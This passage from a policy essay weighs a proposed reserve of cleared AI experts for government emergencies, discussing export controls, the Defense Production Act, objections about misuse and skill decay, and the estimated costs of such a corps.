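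The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Under its charter, it must also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and suggest a stronger response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It therefore gets no new power to enter a company, demand records or stop a test. Some of its leaders do have powers in their own agencies, including Scott Kupor, who heads the office that has to set up the Strategic Reserve.

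The government has at least one way to force a model off the market. In June it removed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from public access by applying export controls to them because of their hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress calls this unprecedented. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they would be less suited to stopping tests inside a company, which was the problem in July.

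President Biden used the Defense Production Act in a 2023 executive order to require AI companies to give the government their safety test results, and President Trump revoked the order at the start of his second term. California requires developers to report serious incidents. A federal equivalent that could survive a change of president would need an act of Congress.

### Objections

An expert who waits years for a call may fall behind, especially in AI, which changes faster than most fields. This is a serious problem for a permanent government team but a much smaller one for a reserve, whose members work on current models every day, as airline pilots keep flying between call-ups. Members would lose familiarity with government procedures and with each other, which the training days are meant to maintain. A member who leaves a laboratory for unrelated work would fall behind, so the office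 should review the list at least once a year.

The worry about misuse is better supported. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for mobilising industry in war into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The threat to Anthropic in February arose from a dispute over contract terms, not an AI emergency. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reported that Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools after it refused. Congress has little say in how presidents use the Act, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2021 that no central body directed its use across the government.

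Supporters of prepared powers can answer that the government improvised with export controls in June because it had nothing designed for the purpose. A narrow law could allow an order to pause a system or preserve its records for, say, 14 days. The order would have to state its evidence, and a judge could overturn it. That would be safer than hurriedly stretching an old law, but a president would still have the old broad powers unless Congress limited them too. Experts may also hesitate to join a reserve that a president could use against a company for reasons unrelated to an emergency, so the law should specify what members can refuse to do.

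Ad hoc volunteers have sometimes been enough, as with the supercomputer consortium of 2020 and the outside researchers at OpenAI after the July attack. In both cases the people with the machines or the records wanted help, and the work involved no state secrets. Volunteers could do little if a company refused to let them in or the system belonged to an intelligence agency.

A government could therefore rely on volunteers and signed agreements for open cases and keep a smaller corps of cleared experts for secret ones. With 50 members and the same office, the corps would cost about $3.8 million a year. On the earlier assumptions about conflicts, clearances and availability, roughly 22 of them could come when called.
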